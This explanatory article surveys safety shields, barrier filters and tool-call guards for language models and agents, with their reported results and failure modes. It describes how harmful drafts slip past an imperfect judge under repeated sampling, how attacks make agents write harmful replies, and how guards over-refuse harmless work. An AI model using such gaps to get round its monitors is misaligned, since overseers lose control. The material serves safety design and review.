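In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use a judge that assigns a cost of zero or more to each step of an answer, and the total discounted cost must stay within a budget d. Their method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining budget z to the state. z starts at d and becomes (z − c)/γ after a step with cost c, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, an answer that has used 7 of a budget of 10 has 3 left.

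The method looks for the policy with the best expected answer quality, but assigns an infinite cost to any answer that exceeds its budget. By the main theorem, if the best policy for this altered problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

The software only approximates that policy. It samples several continuations, each a few tokens long, keeps the most promising, and repeats. In one version, a small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget.

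Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from a standard safety dataset with a budget of 10. The share of answers that stayed within the budget was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The theorem's optimal policy would never exceed the budget, but some of Alpaca's answers did because a short search does not find that policy. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these percentages do not measure how often the cost model is wrong.

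### Steering the internal state

Another approach changes a language model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier b on hidden states, with b(h) ≥ 0 meaning that hidden state h is safe, and uses it as a control barrier function. When a hidden state violates the barrier condition, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, and the model continues writing from the corrected state.

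They trained 14 barriers, one for each risk category, and merged them into a single function. With the small model Qwen2-1.5B, the share of harmful answers on new prompts fell from 22.77% to an average of 4.74% with one barrier and to 0.86% with all 14. A separate classifier judged the answers, so this is stronger evidence than a score from the barrier itself. Each correction took about 2.4 ms.

Steering too strongly damages the model. When Tran and colleagues raised the steering strength from 0.01 to 1 in another experiment with Qwen2-1.5B, the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 29% to 77%, and the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

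Their theorem guarantees that each correction satisfies the merged barrier condition, assuming a simple model of how the hidden state changes from one token to the next. It does not guarantee that the resulting text is harmless. The two can differ because the training labels apply to whole answers. If the last sentence of an answer is dangerous, the hidden states from its harmless opening also count as examples of harm.

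*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a related result for a controller that can adjust one extra token at the start of each prompt. With this controller and under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier defines a valid barrier function for almost all values of the language model's weights. A valid barrier is therefore easy to obtain, but it limits only the classifier's score, not the harm the score is meant to measure.

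*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin that keeps the text a fixed distance from the toxicity threshold. The margin can absorb small errors in the score, but it does not help when the classifier rates a harmful text as clearly harmless.

### A judge that misses 2% of harmful states

Let F̂ be the set of texts that the judge labels harmful. A perfect shield reduces the probability of entering F̂ to zero. The probability of entering the real failure set F is then the probability of reaching a harmful text that the judge missed.

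Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests and, without a shield, would give harmful answers to 1,000 of them. The judge misses 2% of harmful answers, and the shield replaces every answer that the judge flags with a refusal. Twenty harmful answers get through, so the rate of harm falls from 10% to 0.2%. The same judge would score the shielded system as perfectly safe, because the remaining 20 harmful answers are the ones it misses.

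The result is worse if the shield keeps drawing new drafts until one passes. Suppose 90% of the model's drafts for a request are harmful and the judge never flags a harmless draft. Of 1,000 drafts, 18 of the 900 harmful ones and all 100 harmless ones pass, so about 15% of the answers that users receive are harmful. If every draft is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 drafts passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

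The judge's error rate is the same in all these cases, but the shield selects the texts differently. An error rate measured on a fixed test set applies to the texts in that set, whereas a search returns texts because the judge accepted them. If the search also favours helpful drafts, and the harmful drafts are the more helpful ones, it will tend to return harmful drafts that the judge wrongly accepted.

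### Hard limits on tool calls

Shields are much better suited to actions that software can define exactly, such as deleting a file or paying more than $100. Refusing such a command also usually leaves the file or the money where it was, so the agent can always obey the prohibition by doing nothing.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, check every tool call before it runs. The state consists of a trusted snapshot of the database and a log of earlier events. Text returned by a tool never counts as evidence, so a note stating that the customer has approved a payment does not authorise the payment. The designer writes the rules in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. A call runs only if all of these conditions hold:

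- At least one rule permits it.
- Every requirement that applies is met, for example that the customer confirmed this exact exchange.
- No prohibition applies.
- Every check finished without an error.

The researchers prove that every call the software allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. The agent therefore cannot cause a change that the policy forbids if the snapshot is accurate and every consequential call goes through the check. This safety guarantee is strong relative to the written rules because the proof assumes nothing about the language model.

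Five Qwen models acted as customer service agents for a simulated shop, airline and telephone company, under 45 rules. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls without the guard and none with it. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 68.9% when the guard only refused forbidden calls. When the guard also returned the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which was not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%.

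A separate program looks for a permitted call close to the refused one, much as projection finds the nearest safe action. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent proposes spending 70, the program can suggest 40. It found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. The search ran only after the agents had finished, so they never received the suggestions.

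The rules can be too strict or too lenient. On a second benchmark, the guard allowed agents to read data but not change it, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the customer-service tests, another language model compared the agents' behaviour with the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without the guard and 6.5% with the guard and hints. An audit found that some of these flags were the judging model's mistakes, while others concerned requirements that nobody had translated into Lean.

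### Following a whole procedure

An agent that does nothing obeys every prohibition but completes no tasks. A company's travel manual, for example, may require an employee to check the distance before booking, forbid flights under 500 km, and define the task as finished only after a successful booking. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) build a shield for procedures like this.

A language model first translates the manual into linear temporal logic. A program then turns the formulas into a game in which the environment chooses how the tools respond. The game's state records which requirements are still open, and the program marks tool calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks calls that advance the task.

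One version of the shield masks the tokens of unsafe calls, raises the probability of calls that make progress, and rescales the distribution. It still checks the finished call, because two values can each be allowed alone but not together. The other version waits for the agent to propose a call. If the call is unsafe, the shield refuses it and returns an explanation with a suggested next step.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded on all five attempts at a task. On 51 banking tasks, Llama 3.1 improved from 0% to 43% with masking and to 76% with explanations. With explanations, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40% on a set of retail tasks, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%.

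The game analysis is exact for the formulas, but the full system has no such guarantee. The translation loop tests the formulas on example cases, which does not prove that they match the manual. While the agent runs, another language model converts free-text tool outputs into labels such as "under 500 km". If it labels a 400 km trip as longer than 500 km, the shield will allow a flight that the manual forbids.

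### When stopping is not safe

When an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act can cause a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces refusal with a learned fallback policy. Its system, ReGuard, receives a text description of the situation but defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate the worst future safety margin, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and takes over from the agent when the estimate is too low.

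A shopping task shows why a safety filter has to look ahead. The cart must total no more than $50 at checkout, and in one example the agent can remove only five items before then. Removing five cheap items breaks no rule, but the cart is then certain to exceed the budget. ReGuard kept the final total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

In simulated driving, ReGuard's fallback policy reached the goal safely on 77.3% of runs and failed on 18.8%. A version that received the car's true position instead of text succeeded on 85.2% and failed on 13.2%. ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the actions after which its fallback would fail. The monitor is a learned value function, and like others of its kind, its estimates come with no proof of safety. Training requires a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, which few agent tasks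 have.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates an agent's risk of reaching an unsafe state from recorded runs. It describes a household robot's situation with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another to estimate the probability of each move, then calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe combination. If this chance falls below a threshold, the system either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

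| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Given enough data, the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, the strongest version of this guarantee would require between 530 and 100,000 runs per model, but the experiments used 30. The guarantee does not cover errors caused by leaving out a relevant fact. The model describes how one particular agent tends to behave, not what every available action could lead to, so a different agent needs a new model.

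### Harm that no state label captures

A tool-call shield cannot directly block harm caused by the agent's words. Sankar and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make agents write harmful replies. In customer-service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the guard and 30.2% with it. In medical tasks, an agent could do harm just by giving advice that ignored a patient's allergies.

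Judging the text as well would not fully solve this problem, because the same text can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. A paragraph about the lethal dose of a drug may help a nurse prevent an accident and help someone else cause a death. If the state contains only the conversation, and both readers have the same conversation, any label will be wrong for one of them. Adding the reader's identity and intentions to the state would help only if the software could determine them.

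Some harms can be covered by adding information to the state. A shield that limits each payment to $100 still allows fifty payments of $99, but with a running total in the state it can also limit total spending. The correctness of an agent's reasoning cannot generally be expressed as a property of the state, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The survey recommends using shields for irreversible tool calls and permission boundaries, and using estimates of the agent's uncertainty for problems such as confident wrong answers. It found little work that combines the two.

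## Checking the guarantee and recognising its failures

Guarantees for shields and safety filters have the form "if these assumptions hold, the agent stays out of the failure set", sometimes with a stated probability. Anyone deciding whether to accept a shielded system should therefore focus mostly on the assumptions. Six assumptions apply to almost every shield. An engineer can check most of them against the system's logs if the entry for each step includes the estimated state, the proposed action, the executed action, the list of allowed actions and the time the safety check took.

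| Assumption | Sign of a breach | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The failure set is complete | An accident or near miss in a state that the model counts as harmless | Add the missing states and recompute the safe region |
| The system perceives the state correctly | Estimates that jump in ways the dynamics rule out, or that disagree with a second sensor | Allow only actions that are safe in every state the sensors leave possible |
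| The model is correct | A transition that the model rules out, or frequencies outside their intervals | Suspend operation, correct the model and recompute the shield |
| The agent starts in the safe region | An episode whose first state lies outside it | Refuse to start |
| A safe action is always available | An empty list of allowed actions | Hand over to a fallback controller or a person |
| The check finishes on time | An action that ran before its check had finished | Precompute the shield, look less far ahead, or wait where waiting is safe |

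### Missing failures and missing transitions

An incomplete failure set is the hardest breach to find, because the logs and the shield share the same labels. If a drone's failure set contains buildings but not power lines, the log of a flight into a power line looks normal until the data stop. The reviewer needs a list of accidents and near misses from another source, such as repair records, and should check that the failure set includes each one.

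A wrong model is easier to catch. A single transition that a worst-case model rules out, such as a gust that moves the cart two cells, refutes the model even if the cart survives. Including transitions that never happen does not make a shield unsafe, and Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that this remains true when the agent observes only part of the state. If the model uses estimated probabilities, the reviewer can compare the logged frequencies with the intervals used to build the shield.

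### A camera that misreads the state

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Suppose the cart is in cell 4 at speed 3 and must brake, but its camera reports cell 3, where holding speed is allowed. The shield therefore lets it hold its speed. The cart reaches cell 7 at speed 3, where braking can no longer keep it from going over the cliff. The log entry for that decision looks correct, and the first sign of the error comes one step later, when the camera reports cell 7 although the model predicted cell 6.

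*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimate with a set of possible states and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. If an image leaves both cell 3 and cell 4 possible, the cart has to brake. Conformal prediction makes the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This probability applies to each image separately, so at 95%, the chance that at least one set misses the true state over 30 images with independent errors is 79%.

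The calibration images also have to resemble the ones the system will see in use. Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxiway, with a small robot standing in for an aircraft. They collected 5,500 images by placing the robot at random, whereas a working controller visits some positions far more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues suggest recalibrating repeatedly with images from the shielded controller, but leave this to future work.

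Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this dependence on where the controller goes. For each true state, they estimate how often the perception system reports each label, with a Clopper–Pearson interval around each estimate. The shield combines these intervals with the known dynamics to track a range for the probability of each state.

The numbers in their worked example can stand for cells 3 and 4. The probability of cell 3 is at first between 0.4 and 0.6, and then the camera reports cell 3. It does so with probability 0.7 to 0.9 from cell 3 and 0.2 to 0.4 from cell 4. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of cell 3 is now

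0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. Holding the speed is safe only in cell 3, so a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.6 forbids it.

These intervals remain valid under a new controller, but fog can invalidate them by changing how often the camera errs in a given state. The guarantee also weakens with every step, so a guarantee of 95% per step falls to 36% after 20 steps.

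Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 simulations per setting and counted a run as stuck when the shield blocked every action. At the settings with the fewest failures, on a taxiing task with error rates from a real perception system, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%. A shield based on point estimates failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. On a grid where 50 states produce only three different observations, the interval shield cut failures from 16% to 6% but got stuck in 80% of runs. When observations almost identified the state, every shield that the researchers could compute completed 97–99% of runs, so a system that fails in a quarter of its runs needs a better sensor, whichever shield it uses.

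### When no safe action is left

Outside the safe region, the list of allowed actions is empty, so the reviewer should check how the software handles an empty list. If it treats an empty list as "no restrictions", it will switch the shield off in the most dangerous states.

A worst-case model gives no basis for choosing a fallback action outside the safe region, because every action there counts as unsafe. For example, state (8, 2) is outside the safe region of the cart whose brakes hold it against gusts once it has stopped, since a gust during braking would push it over the edge. But if gusts come on 1% of steps, braking leads to a fall with probability 0.01, while holding the speed or accelerating always leads to one. A designer can therefore store a second table with the risk of each action in the states outside the region.

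Shields with a fixed risk threshold can also reach states where they allow no action. Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the total risk under such a shield when perception is perfect, but only if the agent never reaches such a state. They suggest measuring the frequency of these states before deployment and treating each occurrence in operation as an early warning. A longer look-ahead or a different threshold may help, and either was enough in one of their examples.

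A shield that sets its risk threshold relative to the safest action always allows that action, even if it is very dangerous. Because the list of allowed actions is never empty, a reviewer should search the logs for executed actions with a high absolute risk, not just for empty lists.

### Answers that come too late

Some shields calculate risks while the agent is on its way to its next decision. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake* and found that calculation time grew exponentially with the number of steps the shield looked ahead. Every calculation took less than a second for look-aheads of up to 17 steps. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. At nearly 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds.

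The method has no upper limit on its computing time, so Könighofer and colleagues restrict it to tasks in which the agent can wait for the answer. That includes a service robot in a corridor but excludes a cart at speed 3. The reviewer should look at the slowest calculation in the logs and check that a missed deadline triggers the fallback controller, not the unchecked action. A precomputed shield avoids most of the delay, but computing one with a ten-step look-ahead took about six hours for a comparable game, and a new map would require a new calculation.

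### Safe, but stuck behind an obstacle

A filter can satisfy all six assumptions and still keep a robot from finishing its task. Suppose the robot steers towards the point (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at (3, 0). The controller sets the velocity at (x, y) to (−x, −5y), so it corrects sideways errors five times as strongly as forward ones. At (4, 0), the point on the obstacle's edge farthest from the target, this velocity is (−4, 0), which points into the obstacle. The filter replaces it with the nearest safe velocity, which is zero, so the robot stops. If the robot reaches the edge slightly to one side, the strong sideways correction pulls it back to the same point.

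Control engineers call such a resting point a stable equilibrium. If the velocity were (−x, −y) instead, the robot would still stop at exactly (4, 0), but it would slide round the obstacle and reach the goal from any point beside it. The resting point would then be unstable, and a small disturbance would free the robot.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* and warn that a barrier filter can also create endless cycles or paths that run off to infinity, even if the unfiltered controller would reach the goal from anywhere. These failures appear in the logs as continued filter corrections while the position stays the same, repeats or drifts away from the goal.

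Their remedy is to tune the controller and the filter together. A program simulates the filtered system from random starting points and measures how far it stays from the goal. The program then adjusts the controller's gains, the weights that define the "nearest" safe action, and the filter's α, which limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. Each adjustment keeps the unfiltered controller stable.

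In a test with one obstacle, tuning removed the stable resting point, and every simulated path reached the goal. An unstable resting point appeared to remain, which is the best possible result around an obstacle. In a test with five obstacles inside a box, the original system had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After tuning, all the remaining resting points were unstable. The evidence that no stable resting points remained comes from simulated paths, not a proof. The method covers linear systems, and in the tests the controller directly set the velocity of a point in a plane.

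### Preventing failure does not bring success

A robot that waits behind an obstacle forever breaks no safety rule. It violates only a *liveness property*, "the robot eventually arrives". We can't prove this violation from a finite log, because the robot could still arrive after the log ends.

A shield can keep success possible by blocking actions that lead to dead ends, such as a drone using so much battery that it can no longer reach its destination. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield reaches its goal with probability 1 if it gives every allowed action a positive probability. The theorem sets no time limit. In one of their tasks, an agent had to reach an exit while avoiding a faster robot, and it succeeded only 8% of the time when it chose at random among the allowed actions.

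This guarantee also needs a more accurate model, one that contains exactly the transitions that can occur. Extra transitions are harmless when the shield only has to prevent failure, but here they could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

Forcing the agent to make progress is harder. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield may intervene too early, since the agent might have reached the goal by itself later. A deadline solves part of the problem, because "arrive within 30 minutes" is a safety rule and a reviewer can check the log for breaches. The reviewer should ask for such a deadline and test how often the system meets it.

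### When part of the state is hidden

Sometimes even a perfect sensor does not reveal the whole state, for example when another robot is behind a wall. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations instead of states. Finding the policy with the highest return is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP, because there are infinitely many probability distributions over the hidden state.

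A zero-risk shield does not depend on the exact probabilities. It only has to track the set of states the agent could be in and allow only actions that are safe from every state in that set. This makes the problem decidable but very hard, since n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. The cart's 40 states have about 1.1 trillion. Carr and colleagues therefore used a solver that finds safe sets without listing them all. Their shields took a few minutes to compute, and the shielded agents never broke a safety rule during or after training.

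*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, computes a shield for each part, and allows an action only if every relevant shield allows it. For a maze with 257 states, this reduced the computing time from 105 minutes to 25. For one with 401 states, computing a single shield timed out, while computing the divided one took 27 minutes. The paper's safety theorem shows that every action the combined shield allows is safe, but not that the shields always agree on at least one action, so the reviewer still has to count the cases where no action is allowed.

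A shield that tracks only which states are possible can be far too cautious, because it treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49. On Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing task, such a shield found no safe set and blocked almost every run from the first step.

### Several agents at once

Each additional agent multiplies the number of states and joint actions. Six robots with four moves each have 4,096 joint moves. A central shield that observes all the robots can treat them as one large agent, but it needs reliable communication and a model of the whole group. If each robot has to decide from its own observations, most verification problems become undecidable, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

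Suppose two robots reach a crossing together. Each can drive on or wait, and they collide only if both drive on. A central shield can allow the other three joint moves. Separate shields cannot allow all three, because if each robot may drive on, both may do so at once. One of the shields must therefore make its robot wait.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Melcer and colleagues split a central shield into separate ones. Their program starts from one joint action known to be safe, here "both wait". It then adds actions to each robot's list as long as every combination remains safe and each robot can still work out the shield's next state from its own observations. If the program first allows robot 1 to drive on, it cannot allow robot 2 to do the same. The separate shields keep the robots safe without communication, but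 they are more restrictive than the central shield.

Another approach, assume-guarantee reasoning, lets one agent's shield rely on a promise that another agent's shield enforces. For example, a car can follow more closely if the shield of the car in front stops it from braking harder than a fixed limit. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) builds shields this way. Earlier work of this kind required an ordering of the agents in which each relied only on those before it. The 2026 paper certifies sets of promises in advance and lets the agents learn which set earns the most reward.

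*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses both hidden states and separate agents. In its tests, the best combinations of shield and policy had no collisions and still reached many targets. In all these methods, the guarantee depends on every agent running its shield, so a single agent without a shield can invalidate the guarantee for the others.

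### How large a model can be

The largest feasible model depends mainly on what the agent can observe.

| Type of shield | Size handled | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| State fully observed (*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*) | Billions of states | Each added feature multiplies the number of states |
| Calculated during operation (Könighofer and colleagues) | 17 steps ahead in under a second | Time grows exponentially with the look-ahead |
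| Hidden state, single shield (Carr and colleagues) | About 10,000 states | The number of possible sets of states |
| Hidden state, divided shield (Carr and colleagues) | About 49,000 states in 77 minutes | The size of the largest part |
| Uncertain perception, with intervals (Scarbro and Mangal) | 50 states | Many optimisation problems at every step |

The interval shield was already impractical for a model with 82 states. A version that samples possible probabilities needs less computation and handled 344 states, but it has no safety proof. At the setting with the fewest failures, it got stuck in 89% to 100% of runs on the 344-state model, depending on how the researchers chose the perception errors. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a proposal to build an exact shield for a large model with hidden states and noisy sensors, and should ask which features the designers left out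 of the model and why those features cannot affect safety.

### How many test runs are enough

Testing can reveal a broken assumption, but it takes many runs to show that failures are rare. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So n runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 such runs show a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 show a rate below about 0.1%.

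A failure rate of 0.1% per run may still be too high. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day would probably have an accident on the first day.

One failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6% for 300 runs. If the engineers then fix the fault, they have a new system and should start counting runs again from zero. The runs also have to resemble real use, because 300 flights on calm days show little about how the system behaves in a storm.

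Tests must use the deployed system with its shield switched on. Carr and colleagues averaged results over six tasks and found no violations by agents that trained and ran with a shield. Agents that suddenly lost their shield during training averaged 502 violations afterwards, compared with 1,023 for agents that never had one. When the shield was phased out gradually, the average was 5.

Engineers can learn more from each run by causing faults on purpose. Suppose the camera never misreads the state for longer than a second in 300 ordinary runs. The engineers then cause such a misreading in 300 further runs, and the fallback controller prevents an accident every time. The first result puts the frequency of the fault below 1% per run, and the second puts the chance of an accident after it below 1%. Together, they put accidents from this cause below 0.01% per run with at least 90% confidence.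 Showing the same with ordinary runs alone would take about 23,000 accident-free runs. The calculation assumes that the artificial misreadings resemble real ones, and it covers only this fault. For causes that nobody thought to test, the 300 ordinary runs still show only that the failure rate is below 1%.
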